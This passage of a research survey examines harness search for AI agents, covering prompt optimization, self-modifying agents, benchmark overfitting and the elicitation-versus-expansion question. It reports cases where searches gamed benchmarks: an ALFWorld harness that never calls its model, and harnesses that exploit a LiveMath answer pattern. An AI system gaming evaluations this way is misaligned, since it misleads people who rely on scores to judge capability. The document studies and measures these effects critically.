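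On Terminal-Bench 2, the new harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built harness it started from. The difference is one or two of the 89 tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same tasks for the search and the final score. They checked the code for leaked task details and argued that splitting such a small benchmark would have weakened the search.

### Searching over prompts alone, or over the agent's own code

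*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), discussed earlier as an alternative to ACE, can change only prompts. It starts with a short instruction and runs it on a few tasks. A model then reads the traces and written feedback, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set. It also keeps any prompt that is the best so far on at least one task, which preserves variety as AlphaEvolve's bins do.

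One starting prompt contained only an instruction to turn a question and a summary into a search query. The final version was about a page long and included an instruction to search for information missing from the summary. For example, if the question is about the population of a region and the summary covers only one parish, the query should name the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that shifts the weights towards attempts that scored above the average of their group. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the average score on six benchmarks went from 45.2 to 48.9 with GRPO and to 54.9 with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark and GEPA about 3,900, or six times fewer. (The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer comes from the most favourable benchmark.)

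The comparison probably overstates the advantage of optimizing prompts somewhat, because a better-tuned GRPO run might have closed part of the gap. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, GRPO gained 1 point from all those attempts and GEPA gained 20. On a test of following instructions, GRPO scored lower after training than before. GRPO did better on competition maths, 38 to 32, perhaps because instructions can't do much for a small model that makes mistakes in long calculations.

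At the other extreme, an agent can rewrite all of its own code. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. Its agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. If the new version can still edit code, it goes into an archive, where any version can become the parent of a later one. Versions with high test scores and few offspring are the most likely to be chosen as parents.

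After 80 rounds with frozen models, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

The starting agent was weak, however. It could only view or replace whole files, and the search improved it by letting it view a few lines at a time and replace a single string. SWE-agent's developers had reached much the same conclusion in 2024. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of a 200-task sample and the final one 59.5%, but the same model running in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent loop, solves 52.8% of all 500 tasks. Most of the 40-point gain therefore brought the agent up to the level of mini-SWE-agent.

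However, some of the improvement transferred between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent that evolved on that benchmark. The Polyglot-evolved agent's gain on SWE-bench was smaller, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its own archive or its rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

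### How this differs from gradient training

Agrawal and colleagues treat prompts and weights as two sets of adjustable parameters in one optimisation problem. The two kinds of search do have a lot in common:

| | Gradient training | Harness search |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | low loss or high reward | high average score |
| Data | training text or tasks | search set |
| What changes | up to billions of weights | a prompt, or typically 100 to 1,000 lines of code |
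| What guides each change | a gradient for every weight | a model's reading of the failures |
| Length of a run | up to trillions of tokens | roughly 20 to 80 rounds |
| Computation | forward and backward passes | forward passes only |
| Main risk | overfitting | overfitting |

A harness search needs so few rounds because each one uses much more information than a score. For example, the proposer can read that a command failed because a folder didn't exist, and fix that problem. It can also add knowledge from its own training that appears nowhere in the search set, whereas a gradient carries only information from the training data.

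The search uses little compute compared with training. In the largest setting of Lee and colleagues, testing one harness produces up to 10 million tokens of records, so testing 60 produces up to about 600 million. Assuming the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, that takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An agent rereads its history on every call, so the total could be ten times higher or more, but it would still be far below the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training in the draft agreement on artificial superintelligence.

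Both methods overfit because they repeatedly use the same data. Each round of a harness search depends on scores from earlier rounds on the same tasks, so the search can gradually adapt to those tasks even if it never copies an answer.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues developed Harness-Delta Attribution to find out how much of a gain is overfitting. It compares four scores on the search set:

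- S₀, the score of the starting harness
- S_c, the score of the starting harness with as much compute per task as the new one uses
- S_n, the score of the new harness with its shortcuts disabled
- S₁, the score of the new harness as it is

If the new harness makes ten times as many model calls, for example, S_c might come from running the old one ten times and taking a majority vote. For S_n, an AI agent looks for rules that work only because of how the benchmark was built, and disables them with the smallest possible edits. A person checks both steps. The gain ΔS = S₁ − S₀ then splits into

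ΔS = O + T + G

where O = S₁ − S_n is overfitting, T = S_c − S₀ is test-time compute, and G = S_n − S_c is whatever remains.

In one of their SWE-bench results, the new harness solved 13 more of the 48 tasks in the search set than the old one did with a 4-billion-parameter model. About 3 of the 13 came from a rule that warned the model whenever its fix added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful fixes in the search set were short. Another 3 came from making 1.44 times as many calls. The other 7 came from more general changes, such as telling the model when an edit command hadn't changed any file.

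Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of benchmark, search method and model, covering 11 models. The methods were Meta-Harness, SkillOpt (which edits only a document of advice) and AHE (which edits prompts, tools, skills and memory). Four of the 25 gains were too small to distinguish from noise. In the other 21, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and test-time compute for 14%. Together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 cases.

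The averages hide large differences between benchmarks, which the individual results make clear:

| Benchmark | Cases | Overfitting | Test-time compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research maths) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (listing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
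| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

Thirteen of the 21 cases come from the two benchmarks that are easiest to exploit. If each benchmark counted equally, overfitting would account for 44% and test-time compute for 22%. The 54% figure therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks.

The remainder isn't all real improvement either. The audit can miss shortcuts, so O is a lower bound and G is an upper bound. In two of the SWE-bench cases, the remainder was 100% of the gain, yet the new harness did worse than the old one on held-out tasks. Both gains were small, at four and six tasks.

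### A harness that never calls its model

The clearest case of overfitting comes from ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer, redesigned the harness for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The score on the 50 games used in the search rose from 0% to 100%, and the code grew from 66 lines to 503, none of which calls the model.

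The code is an ordinary rule-based program with a table of 47 kinds of object and the places where each is usually found. If the task is to cool a tomato, the program matches the word "cool" to the fridge and looks up where tomatoes tend to be. It checks those places until it finds one, then takes it to the fridge and on to its destination. The model M could be replaced or removed without changing the score, so J(M, H) no longer depends on M.

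A held-out test doesn't reveal the problem. The program succeeded in 93.3% of 120 new games, including task types that Ding and colleagues had kept out of the search set. None of the search games involved cooling anything, so the fridge rule presumably came from what Opus 4.8 already knew about kitchens or about this well-known benchmark. The gain comes from transferring a strong model's knowledge into code, and a game with different wording could break that code.

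### An answer that is always right

In LiveMath, many questions include the option "one of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven". It appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was correct every time. All three search methods exploited this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the sentence and returns that option without calling the model. SkillOpt made the option the default choice in its advice document, and AHE added an instruction about it to the prompt. The AHE run used Claude Opus 4.8 as both proposer and solver and gained 48.6 points, all from overfitting.

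The held-out questions have the same flaw. With the 0.8-billion-parameter model, the new harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that included the recurring option, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). It scored 75 out of 124 overall, about 60%. If it had got 31% of all the questions right, it would have scored about 38, so the shortcut roughly doubled its score. The overall score therefore makes the small model look better at research maths than it is.

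### What defenders of harness search can reply

The standard remedy for overfitting is to choose the final harness by its score on a separate validation set. Ding and colleagues tried this with Meta-Harness in 16 cases. Compared with choosing by search score, it raised the held-out score in 10 cases and lowered it in 6. The average improvement was 8.5 points on SWE-bench and 8.0 on ALFWorld, but only 0.8 on LiveMath, where the validation questions contain the same giveaway option. In 14 of the 16 cases, the held-out gain was still smaller than the gain reported during the search.

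*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* found even less benefit on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers searched on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score over three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. They also compared harness search with letting the model try each task five times and pick its best attempt without access to the tests. Five attempts raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while five rounds of harness search lowered it to 67.4%. The starting harness, a prompt and a command line, may already have been good enough for most of the tasks the models could solve. The researchers' clear gains on ARC-AGI-3, mentioned earlier, came from revising the harness during each game.

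A search for a better harness has to be run only once, unlike extra attempts, which are needed on every task. This is an advantage only if the new harness performs better on future tasks.

Testing on different benchmarks is more convincing than testing on new items from the same one. Lee and colleagues' classification harness averaged 73.1% on nine datasets that the search hadn't used, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 69.6% for a plain prompt with 32 examples. Prompts can also carry over to other models. Those that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, while prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12.

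The most direct reply is to build the safeguards into the search. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, borrow the idea of regularisation, which in ordinary training means penalising a model for being more complicated than it needs to be. Their search limits how many separate edits a new harness may contain, and the limit tightens as the run goes on. A critic, another model call, rejects any edit that mentions specific tasks or answers, which should catch a rule like the one in LiveMath. A new harness must also come within a noise margin of the best score so far. If it clearly beats the current harness, its extra running cost has to satisfy

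ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

where ΔC is the fractional rise in tokens, ΔS is the gain in score, and the two constants set how much extra cost a gain can justify. Parts of the harness that stop helping become candidates for deletion. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a related method, SkillEvoReg, which hides random parts of an advice document during the search, much as dropout switches off random parts of a network during training.

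Xia and colleagues searched on a benchmark of legal work and then tested the result on three other benchmarks of office tasks:

| Harness | Search tasks | New legal tasks | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Search without the safeguards | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Search with the safeguards | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

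The safeguards reduced the gain on the search tasks from 3.4 points to 1.1, but raised the gain on the other benchmarks from 0.6 to 3.9. This is the best evidence so far that a search can find improvements that carry over to different work. The new harness uses 55% more tokens than the starting one, and Xia and colleagues didn't test the starting harness with the same extra compute, so some of the 3.9 points could belong under T. Extra tokens are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the search without safeguards used far more of them and gained only 0.6 points on the other benchmarks. The effect was smaller in coding, where a search on Terminal-Bench raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 82.0% to 83.8%, or nine more tasks out of 500.

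Some users don't need a gain to generalize. A company that processes the same form thousands of times a day might be glad to replace a model with 503 lines of code that do the job for almost nothing. Lee and colleagues also point out that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in weights. Anyone who reads the ALFWorld program can see that it contains a table of objects and never calls a model.

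## Whether the gains draw out existing ability or add to it

After subtracting overfitting and extra compute from a harness gain, researchers still have to explain the rest. The new harness may make the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally, which they call elicitation. Or it may let the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before in any practical number of attempts, which they call expansion. *Elicitation or Expansion?*, the most direct test so far, found mostly elicitation when the model reads a fixed text, and some expansion when it can search or act.

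### What "could already do it" means

People sometimes say a model "could already do" a task if some prompt would make it produce the answer. This definition is too broad. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that one fixed transformer can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt and room to write out its steps. The prompt in their proof is a program in a simple machine language, which the transformer executes. They constructed its weights for this purpose, so the proof doesn't cover trained models. But by this definition, that transformer "could already do" anything a computer can, even though whoever writes the prompt has to supply the program for each task.

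A stricter meaning of "existing ability" is that the model gives the right answer within k attempts, which is what pass@k measures. The phrase can also mean that the weights hold the necessary knowledge, whether or not the model ever expresses it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers from small open models to each of about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet on 9% of the questions, a probe of the model's internal activations ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it.

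The definitions can therefore give different verdicts on the same answer:

| Answer | Some prompt produces it | Appears within k attempts | Weights hold the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Kalamang sentence | yes, with a word list | almost never | no |
| A fact that only the probe finds | yes, if the prompt gives it away | not in 1,000 | yes |
| A lucky guess | yes | yes | no |

Some gains are hard to classify even with good data. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models just the first token of the right answer, which fixed between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens. The models may have already contained those answers but been unable to start them, or the token may have made the answers easier to guess, as a "P" suggests Paris when the question asks for an Olympic host city. To separate these explanations, the researchers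 also tried wrong first tokens that fitted the same type of answer and that the model gave about the same probability. The four models tested this way continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. So the models already had some of the knowledge, and the cue supplied some of the rest.

### Coverage when the text is fixed

*Elicitation or Expansion?* uses the second meaning. It ran the Meta-Harness search with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer, then tested the chosen harness up to 128 times on each task. It compared the results with those of the base model in the starting harness and of a stronger reference model in the same starting harness. The reference was either a larger model or the base model set to reason for longer. For three classification tasks, the base model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters,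 and the reference was the 120-billion-parameter model from the same family.

| Task | Attempts | 20B, starting harness | 20B, new harness | 120B, starting harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges (LawBench) | 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| | 64 | 53.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Diagnosis from symptoms | 1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| | 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Ingredients of a chemical reaction | 1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
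| | 64 | 28.0% | 32.0% | 35.0% |

On LawBench, the new harness put the small model 16.05 points ahead of the large one with a single attempt. The lead reversed at 11 attempts, and at 64 the large model was 4 points ahead.

The test had 100 cases. In the starting harness, the small model solved 53 of them at least once. In the new harness, it solved 49 of those 53 and 7 others. Pass@1 rose by 25.14 points, and 21.02 of those points came from the 49 cases the model solved in both harnesses, so most of the gain came from drawing out existing ability.

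The seven added cases look like real expansion, though. They contributed 4.64 points to the average, so the model solved them in about two-thirds of its attempts after failing all 64 before. The new harness also added seven chemistry tasks, but by the same calculation the model averaged fewer than two successes per task in 64 attempts, and another run could easily reverse that gain.

The attempts also differed from ordinary repeated sampling because the model ran at temperature 0, where it picks the most probable token each time. They varied mainly in which solved examples the harness had put into the prompt, so 64 attempts could use up to 64 different selections of examples, and some of the coverage comes from that extra information. When the researchers had the new harness prepare its store of examples once and reuse it, LawBench coverage fell from 56% to 53%, the same as the starting harness's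 coverage.

The diagnosis scores at 64 attempts are nearly useless as evidence. There are 22 possible diagnoses, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once for 1 − (21/22)⁶⁴ ≈ 95% of patients, about as many as any of the three systems did. The models weren't guessing at random, since the small model reached 92% at 8 attempts in both harnesses, while guessing would reach 31%. But by 64 attempts, a system that varies its wrong answers can match one that has more medical knowledge. Lucky guesses are less likely on LawBench because a case can involve several charges and the model has to name the whole set.

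### Coverage when the model can search or act

The same study used HotpotQA, where the model searches for documents, and AppWorld, where it operates simulated apps. For the base model Qwen3-8B, the reference was Qwen3-32B. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, it was the same model at high effort. Across the full set of tasks, the new harnesses came close to their references or beat them, even at 128 attempts. On the tasks the benchmarks label as hard, no new harness beat its reference at any number of attempts.

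| Hard tasks solved within 128 attempts | Starting harness | New harnesses | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7% | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld | 82.5% | 88.9% to 92.1% | 92.1% |

The HotpotQA percentages imply only 41 hard questions, so the new harnesses fell short of the larger model by two or three questions. But all 40 harnesses from one search stayed below the larger model on the hard questions at every number of attempts. A new search that concentrated on hard questions raised pass@1 on them from 56.88% to 59.28%, almost the larger model's 59.51%, but coverage stayed at 73.17%. On AppWorld, the figures imply 63 hard tasks, and the model solved four to six more of them with the new harnesses than with the starting harness. This counts as expansion, although extra reasoning would have taken the model at least as far.

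One HotpotQA question, about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, shows how a harness can expand what a model can do. Answering it requires a document about that producer, George Litto. The starting harness allowed two searches, but the second only restated the question. The model never reached the document in 128 attempts, and it concluded that the text didn't mention the producer. The new harness searched for the name found in the first search. It reached the document in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

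In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain why extra attempts can't replace a step like this. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the director's name, then use that name in a second search. An agent that can search only once per attempt can't search by name, however many times it starts over, unless it already knows the name.

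Lin and Xu (2025) prove this in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. Suppose a solution must include the output of a function whose values are random but fixed, and a tool can look the value up. A model with the tool gets the value immediately, while the same model without it has to guess. If the value is 256 bits long, each guess has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of being right, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. In their more practical example, a program that checks ten million numbers one by one takes a few dozen tokens to write, but writing out all ten million checks would overflow any context window.

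When the input is a fixed text, a harness can change only how the question is presented and which examples the model sees. In the classification tasks, both harnesses drew their examples from the same pool, so enough attempts with the old one would have turned up nearly everything the new one did. Expansion doesn't require interaction, however, since a single prompt with the Kalamang word list produced it by supplying something the model had never learned.

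### The same dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers had already argued over this question for reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did widen that range.

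Some later results also suggest that training draws out existing ability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training appeared to have taught the model to solve 29 word problems, but the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

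Critics replied that a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and is more likely to do so at least once in hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems the original model solved. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, applied a stricter test to many more solutions, counting an attempt only if another model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts on two sets of competition problems, though not on Minerva. The judging model had 8 billion parameters and sometimes gave conflicting verdicts, so Wen, Liu and colleagues had it check each solution several times.

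The best explanation for the disagreement is that the two sides tested different kinds of problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built tiny models from scratch using artificial arithmetic, so they knew exactly what each one had been trained on. The first training run covered problems of 2 to 10 steps, and reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on those. It did raise pass@128 on longer problems when it used problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally.

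Tool use also seems to matter. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, the model solved 84 of 100 maths problems without tools, both before and after training. On questions that need two linked searches, the trained agent solved five that the original had missed in all 64 attempts, and missed one that the original had solved. Six changes could easily be due to chance. But *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, although their lead shrank or reversed when they were allowed only a few turns per attempt.

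*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a group of eight attempts includes a success only about 0.8% of the time. A harness search can still learn when every attempt fails, because its proposer reads the records of those attempts.

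### How many attempts are enough

A model may still be able to do a task that it has failed 128 times in a row. Its chance of success could be as high as 2.3% per attempt (at 95% confidence), and at that rate another 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The *Blow Out* case is convincing mainly because the records show why the old harness failed.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows without limit, pass@k becomes the share of tasks with a nonzero chance of success. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Claims that ability has expanded therefore make sense only relative to a feasible number of attempts.

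Long tasks blur the distinction further. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will finish about once in a million attempts. If a better harness raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will finish about 12% of the time. The model could already do each step, so the gain is elicitation at the level of single steps, but measuring pass@128 on the whole task will show an expansion. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in trained agents. The original model assigned the agents' individual actions nearly the same probability as its own, but it assigned their complete successful runs a far lower probability than the trained model did.

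### Sorting the earlier cases

The table groups the gains from earlier sections by what the harness mainly adds, and compares each with what the same weights could already do in a practical number of attempts.

| Case | What the harness adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | extra serial computation | expansion on long calculations, little gain on factual questions |
| Kalamang grammar book | new information | expansion |
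| Coding loop in place of a bare model | new actions and their results | expansion |
| One working coding loop in place of another | better reliability | mostly elicitation |
| Repeated attempts on ARC-AGI | more attempts and a way to choose among them | elicitation |
| Notes from earlier tasks | better reliability, some new information | mostly elicitation |
| AlphaEvolve | more attempts, each building on earlier ones | expansion |
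| Harness search | better reliability, sometimes new actions | mostly elicitation |

Whether two of these gains count as elicitation or expansion depends heavily on the definition. With chain of thought, the weights already held every step of the cafeteria sum, so someone who asks only what the weights contain would call the gain elicitation. They would say the same of AlphaEvolve, because its model could already write each useful edit separately. Notes can also produce expansion if they record something the model could only have found out from the environment, such as the layout of a game.

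### Whether ability belongs to the model or the system

One way to avoid these difficulties is to credit the ability to the whole system, the pair (M, H), instead of asking what the model could do by itself. Lin and Xu do this in their proof, which treats the model and its tool as one system with its own probabilities. The approach fits how people use AI, since they are helped or harmed by the system's output. It also fits how models are tested, since a model always runs in some harness. Even the score of 0 out of 128 on the *Blow Out* question came from a model in a particular harness.

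The problem is that a system has no natural boundary. If it can include a search engine, it could also include a human expert who answers the model's questions, and it would then have the expert's abilities. At the other extreme, the household program in the previous section would count as a capable system even though it never calls its model.

A system's ability can also disappear when the task changes slightly. *Elicitation or Expansion?* tested the new classification harness on three other datasets, where its pass@64 was 6 to 11 points lower than the starting harness's. If there were 30 or more short labels, the new harness gave the model a prompt that allowed several answers. This rule suited LawBench, but on a set of bank customers' questions, each with exactly one right label, it led the model to give two labels to a question from a customer who needed a new card and lived in the United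 States. The same weights could still do the task in the old harness.

So it makes sense to credit a system only with what it does on a stated kind of task, and to describe a model by the range of its results across the harnesses people could realistically build. On the *Blow Out* question, Qwen3-8B's results range from 0% to at least 95%.

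## How the gains depend on the base model

A harness helps some models much more than others. A model may be too weak to use a given harness. Above that minimum, the benefit may grow as the model improves, then may shrink once the model does the same thing without help. All three can hold for one method at different levels of ability, though people sometimes treat them as rival claims. Chain-of-thought prompting has gone through all three stages. It made the smallest PaLM model slightly worse at maths problems and tripled the largest one's score, but it now adds almost nothing when used with a reasoning model.

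### A curve that rises and falls

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a task needs one particular step, such as testing a fix before submitting it, and the harness prompts the model to take that step. Let s be the chance that the model takes the step anyway, u the chance that the prompt works when the model would otherwise have skipped it, and b the chance that the model gets everything else right. The success rate is b × s without the prompt and b × (s + (1 − s) × u) with it, so

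gain = b × (1 − s) × u

These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Model | b | s | u | Without the prompt | With it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1% | 3% | 2 |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 18% | 52% | 34 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 86% | 90% | 4 |

Gains from a prompt are largest for models of intermediate capability, because a weak model seldom follows the prompt and usually fails at other parts of the task, while a strong model hardly needs it. The gain from each part of a harness peaks at a different level of model capability, which is higher for parts that are harder to use.

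### Models too weak to use the help

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, adapted harnesses to three small open models on seven routine business tasks, such as approving budget requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the proposer, and it could edit the prompts, the tools and the hooks, which are scripts that run automatically before or after a tool call. The scores are for held-out tasks, and the arrows show the change from a generic harness to the adapted one:

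| Model | Average of seven tasks | Finding anomalies in sensor data | Stock alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4% → 80.2% | 5.0% → 99.4% | 5.0% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 26.9% → 74.8% | 1.1% → 93.9% | 9.4% → 96.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% → 25.0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, generic harness only | 89.7% | 98.9% | 86.7% |

For the budget requests, Gemma got a fixed procedure, a shorter list of tools and a hook that stopped it from sending the same message twice. Its score rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, just above Gemini's 97.3%, at 8% of the cost. Across all seven tasks, Gemma reached 89% of Gemini's average score at 4% of the cost. Yang and colleagues calculate that the savings repay a $20 search after 13 runs on average. But they ran three searches for each model and task and kept the best, and counting all three searches raises that to about 40 runs.

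The paper concludes that less capable models are harder to optimize. The comparison covers only three models, two of which gained almost the same amount (49 and 48 points), so it is better evidence that a model needs some minimum capability to gain than that gains grow steadily with capability. The minimum also varies by task. Ministral gained nothing on the two tasks in the table, but its score for auditing attendance records rose from 0.2% to 63.3%.

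Weak models gain so little partly because they often don't use the help they get. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are saved instructions that an agent has to load before it can read them. On SkillsBench, a set of tasks from many fields, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs and followed it in 14% of those. It therefore loaded and followed a skill in fewer than 4% of all runs, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen also followed the instructions less closely as a run went on. A judging model rated its adherence at 0.52 out of 1 just after loading and 0.13 at the end, while Opus's rating fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

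Oddly, both models gained 5.8 points on SkillsBench. Judging by the percentages, the benchmark has 86 tasks, so each model gained five. Lin and colleagues report each model's best result out of three, which favours lucky runs.

### Improving a harness and profiting from one

The same study tested whether models that are better at tasks are also better at improving harnesses. Seven models each updated the harness for the same three agents. On each of three benchmarks, the best and worst updaters were at most 3.1 points apart. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6. In one task where the agent failed to filter its data, both of these models wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill fixed the mistake.

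The true differences may be larger, because each figure averages three agents, and two of them, Opus and Sonnet, gained less than 3 points on coding even with their best update. Yang and colleagues also got worse harnesses when they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Their proposer had to write working tools and hooks, while the models in the other study mostly wrote instructions, which probably takes less ability.

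The agents differed much more in how far they profited. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Agent | Score before | Gain in points | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 10% |
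| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 10% |

Lin and colleagues suggest that the strong models gained little because they had less room to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, since Haiku failed a third of the tasks and the updates fixed only 7% of those failures. The updates may have recommended things that Haiku already did, or the remaining tasks may have been too hard for any advice to help, but the scores don't show which.

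The curve is less regular on other benchmarks. On a tool-use benchmark, the gains ranged only from 1 to 7 points, and GPT-OSS-120B gained the most. On SkillsBench, Haiku gained the most (15.1 points) and Qwen3-235B the least (1.1).

Measuring gains in percentage points or relative to the starting score can change which model seems to benefit most. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains for three models on three benchmarks each. GLM-5 gained the most points, rising from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the largest relative gain, 132% on the same benchmark. Qwen must have started below 31%, because a 132% gain from 31% or higher would have exceeded GLM-5's 40.6 points.

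### Coding harnesses and the strongest models

Some of the strongest current models seem to lose little or nothing without their developers' coding harnesses. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared 13 models in their own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. The scores come from a chart that Ramp, a business software company, published in a post about using language models as judges. These are the three smallest and three largest losses, with each model's score on a general intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

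| Model | Index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Across all 13 models, the index explains 30% of the variation in the losses (p = 0.051). This evidence is weak, and weaker than the p-value suggests, because micjm ran the test after noticing the pattern in the same chart, though only once. Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index but very different losses. All the scores in the table are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 runs each, and with that many runs a difference could easily shift by 3 points by chance.

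A bigger problem is that each developer's harness is different. The two strongest models in the table come from Anthropic, so the small losses could mean that strong models don't need a special harness, or that Anthropic's harness adds little. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run models of different strengths from one developer in the same two harnesses.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did this with slightly older models. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these results for a generic command-line harness called Terminus 2 and for OpenAI's Codex:

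| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

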